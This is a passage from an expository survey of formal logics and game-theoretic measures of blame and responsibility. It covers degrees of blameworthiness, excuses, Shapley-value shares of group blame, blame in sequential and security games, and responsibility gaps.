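The logic does not determine the right limit. It presumably depends on what is at stake, since people may have to give up more to save a child's life than to rescue a kitten from a roof. A limit also gives little protection from blame if one may add irrelevant details to the charge. Suppose a passer-by walked on the left side of the street and could have walked on the right at no cost. Even at a limit of 0, he is blameable for "the girl died and I walked on the left", because walking on the right would have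 made that statement false.

### From a limit to a degree

One can also use the cost of prevention to measure how much blame someone deserves. The less it would have cost to prevent the harm, the more blameworthy they are. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, combine this idea with probability. Suppose an agent did a and could have done a′ instead. The degree to which a is blameworthy for φ, compared with a′, is

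db_N(a, a′, φ) = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N,

where

- δ is the probability that a leads to φ minus the probability that a′ does, or 0 if this difference is negative;
- c(a) is the expected cost of a, including effort, time, danger and distress;
- N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and determines how much costs matter.

The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of db_N across all alternatives a′. It lies between 0 and 1. The fraction discounts blame for the extra cost of a′, and a larger N makes the discount smaller.

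In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die unless an agent pulls a lever. If the agent pulls it, five will die anyway, and the sixth will die with probability 0.2. The agent does nothing. For the five deaths, δ and the degree of blameworthiness are both 0. For the sixth death, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If pulling the lever costs 10 more than doing nothing and N is 100, the degree is 0.8 × 90/100 = 0.72. If N were 20, it would be 0.8 × 10/20 = 0.4.

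On Naumov and Tao's definition, this agent is not blameable for the sixth death, because pulling the lever would not have guaranteed that the sixth person lived. Degrees of blame seem to fit this case better, since people blame someone who could easily have made a death much less likely, even if they could not have ruled it out.

Under this account, an agent can also bear little blame for an outcome that only a great sacrifice would have prevented. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but with a cost of 99 for Bob's death and an N of 100, his degree of blameworthiness for letting Tom die is only 0.01.

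A low probability can produce the same low number, and a product of probability and cost does not show which of the two made it low. Suppose that a gun within reach of the children in Muscoy had a 1 per cent chance of leading to the girl's death, and that hiding it would have cost nothing and removed the danger. The grandfather's degree of blameworthiness for her death is then also 0.01, although few people would think that he and Bob deserve equal blame. Neither the gravity of the outcome nor intention can explain the difference, because both outcomes are a death and neither man intended one.

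The degree also depends only on what it was reasonable to expect before the agent acted, so it is the same whether or not anyone gets hurt when the gun is left exposed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and treat blameworthiness as one ingredient of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention. They also allow the degree to be calculated from the probabilities the agent should have had, as with the drunk driver.

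### What counts as the cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the cost of prevention with the cost of what the agent actually did. Cao and Naumov call this relative sacrifice. Their own operator uses absolute sacrifice, the full cost of the preventive action. They give two examples to show that each measure is useful in some cases.

A company spends $100,000 on a safety device that does not completely prevent a certain kind of accident. For $100,001 it could have bought one that does. If the accident happens, the relative sacrifice is $1 and the absolute sacrifice is $100,001. Here the relative figure seems right, since the company let people get hurt to save a dollar.

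If the company had instead spent the $100,000 on a warehouse, the relative sacrifice would still be $1, but Cao and Naumov think the absolute figure would then be the better measure. Similarly, in their 2019 paper, they imagine that one of the passers-by in Foshan was on his way to buy a 1,000-yuan wheelchair for his sick child. Paying the girl's medical bill instead would have cost him nothing extra, but he would have had to go without the wheelchair.

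What the agent would have had to give up explains these judgements. A company that buys the better device gives up a dollar and a worse device it no longer needs. A company that buys the device instead of building a warehouse gives up a dollar and the warehouse. Relative sacrifice gives the right result in both cases if the loss of the warehouse counts as a cost of buying the device. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow for this, since the modeller partly decides which consequences of an action count as costs.

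Absolute sacrifice gives a counterintuitive result even in a variant of an example that Cao and Naumov use to explain their framework. In their example, an agent can save a life at a cost of 100 or let the person die at a cost of 99. They say that the sacrifice is intuitively 1, not 100, and exclude such games by requiring every agent to have an action that costs nothing. Adding a third option, such as walking away at no cost, satisfies the requirement. But if the agent then lets the person die at a cost of 99, the sacrifice needed to save the person is still 100 on the absolute measure.

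### Excuses

People also excuse what they did by pointing out that it might have turned out better than the alternative. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) formalises this as an exchange between an accuser and an agent. The accuser names another strategy that would have led to a better result, given what everyone else did. The agent has a "weak excuse" if the others could have acted in a way that made the agent's strategy turn out better than the one the accuser named. The agent is "weakly responsible" if the accuser can name a strategy against which the agent has no such excuse.

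This definition matches what most people would say about the two cases that divided the two readings of "could have prevented". A player who shows rock against paper would have won with scissors, but the player has an excuse and is not to blame, because against rock, scissors would have lost and rock would have drawn. When only Ann opens her gate in the one-gate game, the accuser says that she should have kept it shut. If a dry valley is all that matters, opening the gate is never better than keeping it shut, so Ann has no excuse and is to blame.

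Ann is still blameless under the definition when Ben opens his gate too, because keeping hers shut would not have given a better result. Weak excuses can also be too easy to find. Suppose Ann's crops get water only if her gate is open, and a dry valley matters far more than her crops. Only Ann opens her gate, and the valley floods. She can reply that if Ben had opened his gate, the valley would have flooded anyway, and opening hers would at least have saved her crops. This counts as an excuse, even though she flooded the valley to save her crops.

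Parker and colleagues also define a strong excuse, which requires that the agent's strategy could have been better by at least as much as it was actually worse. The example of Ann's crops would not meet this test. They show that strong excuses can lead to circular advice, in which each of three strategies seems better than the next and the last seems better than the first. They therefore work mainly with weak excuses, and suggest that both of their notions of responsibility, with and without excuses, should guide an agent's choice. This fits the idea that an excuse reduces responsibility but may not remove it.

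### Costs that fall on a group

A coalition's total cost doesn't show how that cost is divided among its members. Cao and Naumov observe that a group of ten could reasonably be blamed for breaking a rule that would have cost them $19 in total to follow, less than $2 each. The same seems true of a million people and a total of $1,999,999. But the total is also $1,999,999 if one person has to pay $1,000,000 and everyone else pays $1. Cao and Naumov exclude negative costs for a related reason. If prevention would have cost Alice $1,000,000 and earned Bob the same amount, the pair's total cost would have been zero despite Alice's loss.

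Limiting each member's cost separately would avoid this. In the fire game, the pair would then be blameable at a limit of 5, the cost of Alice's part, rather than 8. The Joint Responsibility axiom would hold with the larger of the two limits instead of their sum. Cao and Naumov keep the sum, which suits cases where the members can compensate each other.

Groups also face the cost of organising themselves. In the example of the hundred fishermen, the lake loses all its fish if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman expects that ten others will overfish anyway, so his own choice hardly affects the probability of losing the fish, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives him a degree of blameworthiness close to 0. Yet the fishermen as a group are to blame if they could have agreed on a limit.

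Friedenberg and Halpern therefore apply the formula to groups. They compare two probability distributions instead of two actions, one for what the group expected without coordination and one for what it could have brought about by coordinating. The cost of coordinating includes whatever it requires, such as installing sensors or lobbying for a law. If the fishermen had no common language, this cost would be high enough to cancel almost all of the group's blame.

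In Friedenberg and Halpern's main example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill. One member votes no and thinks each of the other six has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also thinks each member who joins a campaign of social pressure would raise everyone's chance by 5 percentage points, at a cost of 100.

1. Without a campaign, the probability that at least four of the other six vote yes is about 0.544.
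2. If all seven join, each of the six has a 95 per cent chance of voting yes, and the bill passes with a probability of about 0.998.
3. The difference, δ, is about 0.453, and the campaign costs 700.
4. Friedenberg and Halpern's results fit N = 5,000, which gives the group a degree of 0.453 × 4,300/5,000, or about 0.390.

### Dividing blame among the members

A degree of blame for the whole committee does not determine how much blame each member deserves. Cao and Naumov consider using costs to divide the blame but conclude that this probably cannot work. If prevention would have cost Alice $2 and Bob $5, perhaps Alice is more responsible because her part was cheaper. But there may be another way to prevent the harm that would have cost Alice $5 and Bob $2.

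Friedenberg and Halpern instead start from three requirements. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group. Renaming the agents must not change anybody's share. And if an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one situation as in another, the agent's share must be at least as large in the first situation. A theorem that H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 shows that only the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the gains of cooperation, meets all three.

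To calculate it, imagine that the agents join a group one at a time. Each newcomer adds something to the group's blame, possibly nothing. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what the agent adds over all possible orders of joining. If v(S) is the blame of group S and there are n agents, agent j's share is

Σ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! × (v(S) − v(S without j)),

where the sum covers every group S that contains j.

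Baier and colleagues use the same rule with a simpler v. They set v(S) = 1 if S contains a responsible coalition and 0 otherwise. In the one-gate game, v is 0 for Ann and for Ben, since neither could have guaranteed a dry valley alone, and 1 for the pair. There are two orders:

- If Ann joins first, she adds 0 and Ben adds 1.
- If Ben joins first, he adds 0 and Ann adds 1.

Each has a share of (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. In the two-gate game, v is 1 for Ann, for Ben and for the pair. Whoever joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so the shares are again 1/2 each. The Shapley value therefore gives the same result whether each could have prevented the flood alone or they could have done so only together.

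Baier and colleagues also calculate shares on the but-for reading, which holds fixed the choices of everyone outside the group. This makes a difference when only one person opens a gate.

| Flood play | Shares based on power whatever the others do | Shares based on the but-for reading |
|---|---|---|
| Two-gate game, both open | Ann 1/2, Ben 1/2 | Ann 1/2, Ben 1/2 |
| One-gate game, both open | Ann 1/2, Ben 1/2 | Ann 1/2, Ben 1/2 |
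| One-gate game, only Ann opens | Ann 1/2, Ben 1/2 | Ann 1, Ben 0 |

The but-for shares agree with common sense in all three rows. When two people cause an overdetermined flood, each gets a share because they split the pair's blame, although neither could have prevented the flood alone. The shares based on power assign Ben half the blame for a flood he did nothing to cause.

Elections show the same contrast. Suppose a candidate loses a secret ballot by four votes to seven. On the reading based on power, each of the eleven voters has a share of 1/11 in the defeat, including the four who voted for the loser. On the but-for reading, only the seven who voted for the winner have a share. (Baier and colleagues give it as 1/4, but seven equal shares that add up to 1 must be 1/7 each.)

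Shapley shares assign no blame to irrelevant members, without needing a minimality condition. Carl's choices do not affect the water, so he never adds anything to a group's blame and his share is 0. Shares can also be unequal. In the salsa team, the woman and either man could have guaranteed a matching pair, but the two men together could not. She completes a capable group in four of the six orders of joining and each man does so in one, so her share is 2/3 and theirs are 1/6 each. She was no more careless than the men, and her share is larger because the team had only one woman. This suggests that the share measures power rather than fault.

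The requirement that shares add up to the group's blame is also open to doubt. In the missile example, the president and the two officers could each have prevented the launch alone, and each has a share of 1/3. If two more officers' keys were also necessary, the president's share would fall to 1/5, although he would have the same power and would have used it just as badly. Courts sometimes hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the full amount of the damage. Friedenberg and Halpern reply that the law has other aims besides measuring blame. They also mention the philosopher David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that some collective responsibility cannot be divided at all, much as no single ingredient accounts for a fixed part of a stew's flavour.

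In the committee example, the member who voted no has a share of about 0.073 in the group's blame of 0.390 if changing her own vote would have cost her 2,000, and 0.120 if it would have cost only 500. A colleague with the same beliefs who voted yes still has a share of 0.022, because she could have joined the campaign. Another who voted no but expected only 40 per cent support has a share of 0.125. These shares are not parts of one total, since Friedenberg and Halpern calculate each from a different member's beliefs or costs. Dividing the blame among all seven members would require using the same beliefs and costs for everyone.

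### Shares when outcomes depend on chance

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley division to games in which actions lead to outcomes only with some probability. In its example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction. Braking fails to stop car 1 with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

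For each group of agents, Mu and Najib ask how likely the crash would have been if the group's members had acted as they did while everyone else did their best to prevent it.

| Cars that still do not brake | Lowest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| both | 1 |
| car 1 only | 0.6 |
| car 2 only | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Car 1's failure to brake raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6 if car 2 brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it does not. These are increases of 0.48 and 0.8, so car 1's share of responsibility is their average, 0.64. For car 2 the increases are 0.08 and 0.4, and the average is 0.24. Car 1 has the larger share because its braking would have reduced the risk more. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that would have existed even if both cars had braked. Nobody is responsible for that part, which is a sensible allowance for bad luck.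 Under Naumov and Tao's definition, however, neither car is blameable for the crash, and nor is the pair, because no combination of actions could have ruled it out.

If chance plays no part, Mu and Najib's method gives the same shares as the but-for version of Baier and colleagues' method. A group's actions make a flood certain exactly when the people outside the group could not have prevented it given those actions, so reversing each order in which people join the group turns one calculation into the other. In the one-gate game, Ann and Ben each have a share of 1/2 if both open their gates, and Ann has the whole share if only she opens hers. Mu and Najib say that their measure reflects the principle of alternative possibilities. It does so for groups, but individuals can have a share in an outcome they had no power to prevent.

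They also state that an agent's responsibility never decreases when one describes an avoidable outcome more broadly. The one-gate game is a counterexample. When both gates are open, Ann's share in "Ann's gate is open" is 1, since only she controls that gate. This statement implies "the valley floods", but her share in the flood is 1/2. Similarly, Ann is blameable for opening her gate but not, on her own, for the flood.

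Mu and Najib also model agents who take responsibility into account when they choose. Each agent's utility is its expected reward minus λ times its degree of responsibility, where the constant λ sets how much responsibility matters. They look for Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no agent would do better by changing its own strategy alone. For the junction, they find an equilibrium in which car 1 brakes with a probability of about 0.42 and car 2 with a probability of 0.625. These two probabilities are unreliable, because the formula behind them sets car 1's responsibility to 0 however rarely it brakes, which contradicts the 0.64 they calculated earlier.

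## Blame when agents move in turn

When agents act in turn, they can gain or lose the power to prevent a harm from one move to the next. Naumov and Tao use a small game to show that their one-shot definition needs refining for such cases. Ann moves first, then Ben, then Ann again, and each move is 0 or 1. If either of the first two moves is 0, the game ends with p true. If both are 1, Ann's second move makes p false if it is 0 and true if it is 1.

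At the start, Ann has no strategy to prevent p, because Ben may play 0. Suppose all three moves are 1, which makes p true. If each agent's complete plan for the game counts as a single action, only the pair is blameable under the one-shot definition. But Ben's move gave Ann a chance to prevent p on her own, and she did not take it. Naumov and Tao conclude that she is to blame.

The repaired definition therefore looks at the whole path of the game. Agent a is counterfactually responsible for φ if

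1. φ is true at the end, and
2. at some point on the path actually taken, a had a strategy that would have made φ false whatever the others did from then on.

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version of this definition for groups. Qi Shi's *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* uses the version for individuals, written C_a φ. In the three-move game, Ann satisfies condition 2 at her second move.

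### Working back from the end

Shi represents a sequential game as a tree. Each branching point belongs to one agent, who chooses where the game goes next, and the ends of the branches are the outcomes. To find the points from which agent a can force an outcome in a set X, one starts at the ends and works back:

1. Mark every outcome in X.
2. Mark a point that belongs to a if at least one of the next points is marked.
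3. Mark a point that belongs to anyone else if all the next points are marked.

The marked points form the set win_a(X). From any of them, a can force an outcome in X by always moving to another marked point. Agent a is responsible for φ if φ is true at the end and the path passes through a point in win_a(¬φ), where a could have forced φ to be false.

Shi's main example is a real petition for clemency. In 1984 a court sentenced Barry Beach to 100 years in prison for killing seventeen-year-old Kim Nees. His attorney petitioned for clemency in 2014. Under Montana's procedure at the time, a board first denied or recommended clemency. If the board recommended it, the governor could grant or refuse it.

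We can find who could have kept Beach from staying in prison by marking the only outcome in which he goes free, and then, for each agent, the decision points from which that agent can guarantee it. For the governor, his own decision point is marked because he can grant clemency there, but the starting point is not, because the board may deny the petition. For the board, neither point is marked, because the governor may refuse whatever the board recommends. Preventing Beach's release is easier, since the board can do it at the start and the governor can do it by refusing if the petition reaches him.

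| Order | Decisions | Beach | Responsible for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board first | board denies | in prison | nobody |
| Board first | board recommends, governor refuses | in prison | governor |
| Board first | board recommends, governor grants | free | board; governor |
| Governor first | governor refuses | in prison | nobody |
| Governor first | governor agrees, board denies | in prison | board |
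| Governor first | governor agrees, board agrees | free | board; governor |

Reversing the order swaps the two roles. A governor who refuses clemency is responsible for Beach's imprisonment if the board has already recommended clemency, but not if he decides first, because the board might have denied it anyway. In the first row, where the board's denial is the only decision made, the board is not responsible in this sense either, because the governor might have refused clemency too. Shi holds the board responsible in a different sense, for seeing to it that Beach stays in prison.

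If each agent acts only once, a formula can replace the tree. Jiang and Naumov's formula for the claim that an agent could have guaranteed a result is true if, given the earlier moves, the agent had a move that would produce the result whatever moves followed. Let b mean that the board supports clemency and g that the governor does, so that Beach goes free if b ∧ g is true. If the board moves first, it can guarantee his release only if ∃b ∀g (b ∧ g) is true, which it never is. The governor can guarantee it if ∃g (b ∧ g) is true, which happens exactly when the board has supported clemency.

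### Responsibility for someone else's responsibility

C_a φ is itself true or false at each outcome, so an agent can be responsible for it too. Suppose the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses. The governor is responsible for Beach's imprisonment, and the board could have prevented him from being responsible by denying the petition. The board is therefore responsible for the governor's responsibility, which Shi writes as C_b C_g "Beach is left in prison".

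In a one-shot game without the minimality condition, anyone blameable for another agent's being blameable is also blameable for the outcome. Here, the board is blameable for the governor's being blameable but not for the imprisonment. Yet it would be strange to reproach the board. It did what it could for Beach, and the governor would have avoided blame only if the board itself had kept Beach in prison.

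*Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) gives a more natural example. A careless guard lets a prisoner escape, and the prisoner murders someone. The prisoner is responsible for the murder, and the guard is responsible for the prisoner's being responsible. However, if guarding the prisoner properly would have prevented the murder, the guard is also responsible for the murder itself. The nested formula then adds no information, because a strategy that prevents φ also prevents anyone from being responsible for φ. For the same reason, C_a C_a φ is equivalent to C_a φ.

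Shi and Naumov recommend nested responsibility for cases where the agent who acted directly is not a proper target of blame, such as a child, an animal or an autonomous machine. They still treat such an agent as a player in the game. If the boy in the Muscoy case counts as a player, his grandfather is responsible for the boy's responsibility, but exempting the boy from blame requires a separate judgment.

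Checking a formula of this kind takes time proportional to |φ| · |G|, where |φ| is the length of the formula and |G| is the number of points in the tree. This is fast for a given tree, but trees grow quickly as decisions are added, and a game of twenty successive yes-or-no decisions has more than two million points.

### Why the order matters

The two clemency games have the same table of agents' plans and results. In both, Beach goes free only if the board and the governor both support him. Shi and Naumov point out that no definition based on such a table can distinguish the two orders of moves, although the sequential definition gives them different verdicts.

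The order matters because the second agent knows what the first has done. Shi and Naumov illustrate this with a game of matching pennies in which one player chooses a picosecond before the other. The second player still cannot see the first choice, so the delay makes no important difference. Yet if both choose heads, the second player is responsible for the match under the definition above, because she could have chosen tails. A governor who had to seal his decision in an envelope before learning the board's view would be in the same position.

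The remedy is to apply the know-how requirement to points in the tree that the agent cannot tell apart. Yazdanpanah and colleagues include this requirement in their definition and add a minimality condition, meaning that no smaller group could have prevented the outcome at any point on the path.

The main example is the poisoning of a king. Four leaders visit him, each with a pill. North has 1 gram of poison and East has 3, while West has 3 grams of an antidote and South has 5. A gram of one substance neutralises a gram of the other, but 4 grams of either are lethal. North and East get access to the king's wine first, then West and South, and nobody sees what anyone else does. All four drop their pills into the wine, and the king dies from the 4 surplus grams of antidote.

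No leader could have saved the king alone, but South could have done so with any one of the others. For example, West could have used his pill while South kept his. This would have worked whatever North and East had done, so South and West, the second pair, could still have saved the king after 4 grams of poison had gone into the wine. North, East and West could also have saved him without South. Yazdanpanah and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the responsibility, assigning 1/2 to South and 1/6 to each of the others. They say that leaders with more poison bear more responsibility, but North and East have equal shares even though North's pill is a third the size of East's.

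### Responsibility before and after the event

Baier and colleagues distinguish a coalition's responsibility before the game from its responsibility for a particular play of the game. A coalition is forward responsible for a harm if it is a minimal coalition that has a strategy at the start guaranteed to prevent the harm. It is strategically backward responsible on a play that ends in harm if it is a minimal coalition that had such a strategy at some point on that play, given what its members knew.

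When the board moves first in the clemency game, only the board and the governor as a pair are forward responsible for Beach's imprisonment, since neither agent can guarantee his release from the start. If the board denies the petition, the pair is also backward responsible. If the board recommends the petition but the governor refuses it, the governor alone is backward responsible.

Baier and colleagues prove a general connection between the two notions. If nobody forgets what they knew or did earlier, which game theorists call perfect recall, a coalition is forward responsible for a harm exactly when

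- it contains a backward responsible coalition, possibly itself, on every play that ends in the harm, and
- no smaller coalition has this property.

The pair in the clemency game meets both conditions, but the governor alone does not, because he is not responsible when the board denies the petition.

If a coalition can prevent the harm from the start, it has a chance to prevent it on every play, since every play begins there. For the converse, suppose that a coalition has a chance to prevent the harm on every play that ends in it. At the first such chance on each play, the coalition has a plan that works from there. With perfect recall, two different first chances cannot lie on the same path, so these plans never conflict and the coalition can combine them into one. Every harmful play must pass through one of these first chances, where the combined plan prevents the harm, so the plan works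 from the start.

The members of a coalition must also be able to share what they know. Suppose one player sets a lock to red or blue, a second sees the colour, and a third must press the matching button without having seen it. Each setting has a plan that opens the lock, but the third player cannot know which plan to follow unless the second player shares the colour. Baier and colleagues therefore treat a coalition as a single player who remembers everything its members have seen and done.

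Yazdanpanah and colleagues state a simpler theorem, that a group is backward responsible exactly when it is forward responsible at some point on the path. Under their definition, backward responsibility does imply forward responsibility at some point, but the reverse can fail. If the governor refuses a recommended petition, he and the board were forward responsible as a pair at the start. They are not backward responsible as a pair, because the minimality condition applies to the whole path and he could later have freed Beach by himself.

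The assumptions about memory also affect how hard it is to check responsibility. Baier and colleagues show that one can check in polynomial time whether a coalition is responsible. In the model of Yazdanpanah and colleagues, where agents do not remember earlier moves, this check is at least as hard as any problem in NP, a class that includes many problems with no known efficient solution.

### Security games

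In a security game, a defender commits to a strategy for protecting several targets, and an attacker observes that strategy before choosing which target to attack. *Blameworthiness in Security Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) describes an airport where the defender divides patrol time between two terminals. The attacker can learn the division by visiting repeatedly, but does not know where the patrol will be on the day of the attack. The attacker's expected payoff is the expected number of deaths minus the cost of the attack converted into lives.

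| Patrol time at terminals 1 and 2 | Payoff from attacking terminal 1 | Payoff from attacking terminal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 53 | 86 |
| 50% and 50% | 98 | 60 |
| 25% and 75% | 143 | 34 |

If the defender divides the time equally between the terminals and the attacker chooses terminal 2, the attacker is blameable for a payoff below 98, since attacking terminal 1 would have yielded 98. Naumov and Tao imagine the mastermind behind the attack blaming the attacker for this, so "blameable" has no moral sense here. If the defender spends 75 per cent of the time at terminal 1 and the attacker chooses that terminal, the payoff is again below 98, but the attacker is not blameable because neither terminal would have yielded more than 86.

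Whether the attacker can prevent φ depends on the defender's choice, so the axiom Fairness fails for the attacker. The axiom holds for the defender, who moves first and so has the same power to prevent φ on every play.

The difference in information also makes one kind of blame definable from the other. Let A φ mean that the attacker is blameable for φ and D φ that the defender is. Then

D φ is equivalent to φ ∧ ¬N(¬φ → A ¬φ).

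The second part means that φ is false on some play where the attacker could not have made it true. This holds exactly when the defender has a choice that rules φ out. Naumov and Tao state that no such definition is possible when the two sides choose simultaneously.

Another new axiom is A(φ ∧ ψ) → (A φ ∨ A ψ). An attacker blameable for a conjunction is blameable for at least one of its parts, because any response that makes the conjunction false makes one part false. The same principle does not hold for the defender. Suppose a strong patrol would limit the attacker to hitting one terminal but let the attacker choose which. If the defender omits the patrol and both terminals are hit, the defender is blameable for the conjunction but not for either hit individually, because the defender could not have guaranteed the safety of either terminal.

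### Early and late chances

Under the sequential definition, a chance to prevent harm counts equally whenever it occurs. In the missile example from *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, the president is as responsible as the officers who act later. An agent who misses ten chances is also no more responsible than one who misses a single chance.

A good reason to count early chances to prevent harm is that people could otherwise escape blame by giving up their power before the harm occurred. For example, a captain who sails without lifeboats cannot save the passengers once the ship is sinking, but could have saved them by loading the boats in port.

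Early and late chances to prevent an outcome need not carry equal weight. The careless guard and the escaped prisoner are both responsible for the murder, but most people would blame the murderer far more. Murder was only one of many possible results of the guard's carelessness, but it was certain once the prisoner acted. If one escape in a hundred leads to a murder and proper guarding would prevent escapes, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives the guard a degree of blameworthiness of at most 0.01, while the prisoner's can be as high as 1. The difference comes from the probabilities, not the timing. A guard who knew that the prisoner would kill someone would deserve much more blame, although his chance to prevent it would be just as early.

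*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) also grades responsibility. One of its measures adds up the avoidable risks of a bad outcome that a group took across all its choices. Someone who repeatedly ignores a danger can then bear more responsibility than someone who ignores it once.

Another problem with the sequential definition is that one person's wrongdoing can remove another's chance to prevent the harm. Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss a desert traveller with two enemies. The first poisons the water in his canteen, the second later empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst. The second enemy could not have saved him by leaving the canteen alone, because the water was poisoned. The first could not have guaranteed his survival, because the second might have emptied the canteen anyway. Only the pair is therefore responsible,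 although the second enemy would have been responsible alone for the same act if the first had done nothing.

People who do the same thing can also receive different verdicts because one of them acts later. In an example from Baier and colleagues, three accident victims need first aid, and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. The first and third help, the second and fourth do not, and a victim dies. Only the fourth is strategically responsible, because she knew that her help would save the last victim, whereas the second could hope that others would step in. This is a reason to blame the second less than the fourth, but hardly to excuse the second completely.

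Baier and colleagues' causal notion, which holds the other agents' plans fixed, treats the second and fourth bystanders alike. If the first and third would have helped anyway, either the second or the fourth could have made the difference, so each has a share of 1/2. The notion can also give a larger share to an agent who had an earlier chance to help than to one who had a later chance. Suppose that only the first bystander helps, but the fourth would have helped if the third had. The third then has a share of 2/3 in the failure to save everyone, while the second and fourth have 1/6 each.

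## Outcomes for which no individual is to blame

A harm falls into a responsibility gap if it happens and no individual is responsible for it. In a one-shot game with agents a₁, …, aₙ, the gap for φ consists of the plays on which the following formula is true.

G φ = φ ∧ ¬B_{a₁} φ ∧ … ∧ ¬B_{aₙ} φ

The formula matters only if φ could have been false, since nobody should be to blame for something inevitable.

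In the one-gate game, let φ be "the valley floods". Neither Ann nor Ben alone can guarantee a dry valley, so ¬B_Ann φ and ¬B_Ben φ are true on every play, and G φ is true exactly when φ is. Every flood is therefore in the gap, even when only Ann opens her gate. The two-gate game has no gap, because Ann and Ben are both blameable for its only flood.

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe a river with the same structure as the one-gate game. It takes 15 kilograms of a pollutant to kill the fish, and each of two factories has 20 kilograms to dump. Either factory can kill the fish alone, so neither can guarantee their survival and neither is responsible if they die. If each factory had only 10 kilograms and both dumped it, both would be responsible. The larger loads make the river less safe, yet neither factory is individually to blame, which is a good reason to distrust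 the verdict that neither is responsible.

Some philosophers also use the term "responsibility gap" for harms caused by a child, an animal or a machine that cannot bear blame, whereas in these games the gap comes from how the agents' choices combine. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses partial gaps in disasters such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill, where some individuals are responsible but their combined responsibility seems too small for the damage. The formula G φ cannot express a partial gap, because it is false if even one agent is responsible.

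### Blaming the group

Ann and Ben as a pair are blameable for every flood in the one-gate game. This closes the responsibility gap only if a group can be to blame when none of its members is.

In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that some groups can themselves be to blame. One of his examples is the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company running the ferry had very poor safety standards, but no individual was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List would allow the company itself to be blamed, in addition to any blame its employees deserve.

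List does not think that the existence of gaps proves his view. Some harms may, unfortunately, have no culprit. If pedestrians happen to converge in a way no one could have foreseen and a stampede results, and neither they nor the police did anything wrong, there may be no more blame to assign than after an earthquake. He therefore asks what a group must be like to bear responsibility. It must be able to make moral judgments and act on them, have access to the relevant information, and have a free choice between alternatives. A company with suitable procedures can meet these conditions, but a random collection of people is likely to fail all three.

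If Ann and Ben are strangers, they are a random collection. The formal definition makes them blameable as a pair, although they had no way of choosing their actions together. List also cites Virginia Held, who argued in 1970 that if a random collection is responsible for something, each of its members seems to be responsible too. She thought this inference fails only for organised groups, which have a method of making decisions. On her view, two strangers cannot be to blame together unless each is to blame individually, whereas the formal definition allows the pair to be blameable when neither person is. For unorganised groups, B_C is better understood as meaning that the members had a joint power to prevent the outcome and did not use it than as meaning that they are to blame.

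The strongest evidence that organised groups are different comes from a puzzle about courts. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if the contract was valid, it prohibited a certain action, and he took that action.

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do it? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Was it prohibited? | yes | no | yes | yes |
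| Was the contract valid? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Is he liable? | no | no | no | no |

If the court votes on each of the three questions and bases its verdict on the majority answers, it finds the defendant liable even though every judge thinks he is not. The philosopher Philip Pettit concluded that no judge would be responsible for this verdict.

In a draft of *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2009) call such conclusions "too quick". According to Duijf and Van De Putte, they later argued that the court's procedure has no gap if the judges may vote untruthfully. As the table shows, Judge 1 could have changed the verdict by also voting no on the first question, and each of the others had a similar option. Every judge could therefore have prevented the verdict on the but-for reading, but none could on Naumov and Tao's reading, because two votes are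 enough to settle each question. The but-for reading closes the gap here only by blaming judges for failing to misreport their views, which would be odd.

Braham and van Hees's *Voids or Fragmentation* assigns responsibility only to individuals, and only if they contributed to an outcome and had an alternative less likely to contribute. Gaps can still occur, as when two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether at Grand Central Station or at Café Central, and go to different places. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, since neither had a choice that made it less likely. In the one-gate game, however, the gap disappears. Ann is responsible for the flood when she opens her gate, because she contributes to it and could have avoided contributing by keeping the gate shut. Much of the trouble with the one-gate game thus comes from requiring that an individual could have guaranteed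 a dry valley, rather than from anything peculiar to groups.

Braham and van Hees regard gaps as loopholes in morality, because holding people responsible is supposed to guide their conduct. But they prove that, under general conditions, a procedure without a dictator can avoid gaps only if it allows responsibility to fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. Suppose a hiring committee's vote ends in a three-way tie between a male social choice theorist, a female social choice theorist and a male econometrician, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of the male theorist. A member who voted for the woman is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist but not for the appointment of a man, and the reverse is true of a member who voted for the econometrician. Fragmentation seems to describe accurately what each of them did, and it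 seems a smaller defect than having nobody responsible.

### Two agents and three

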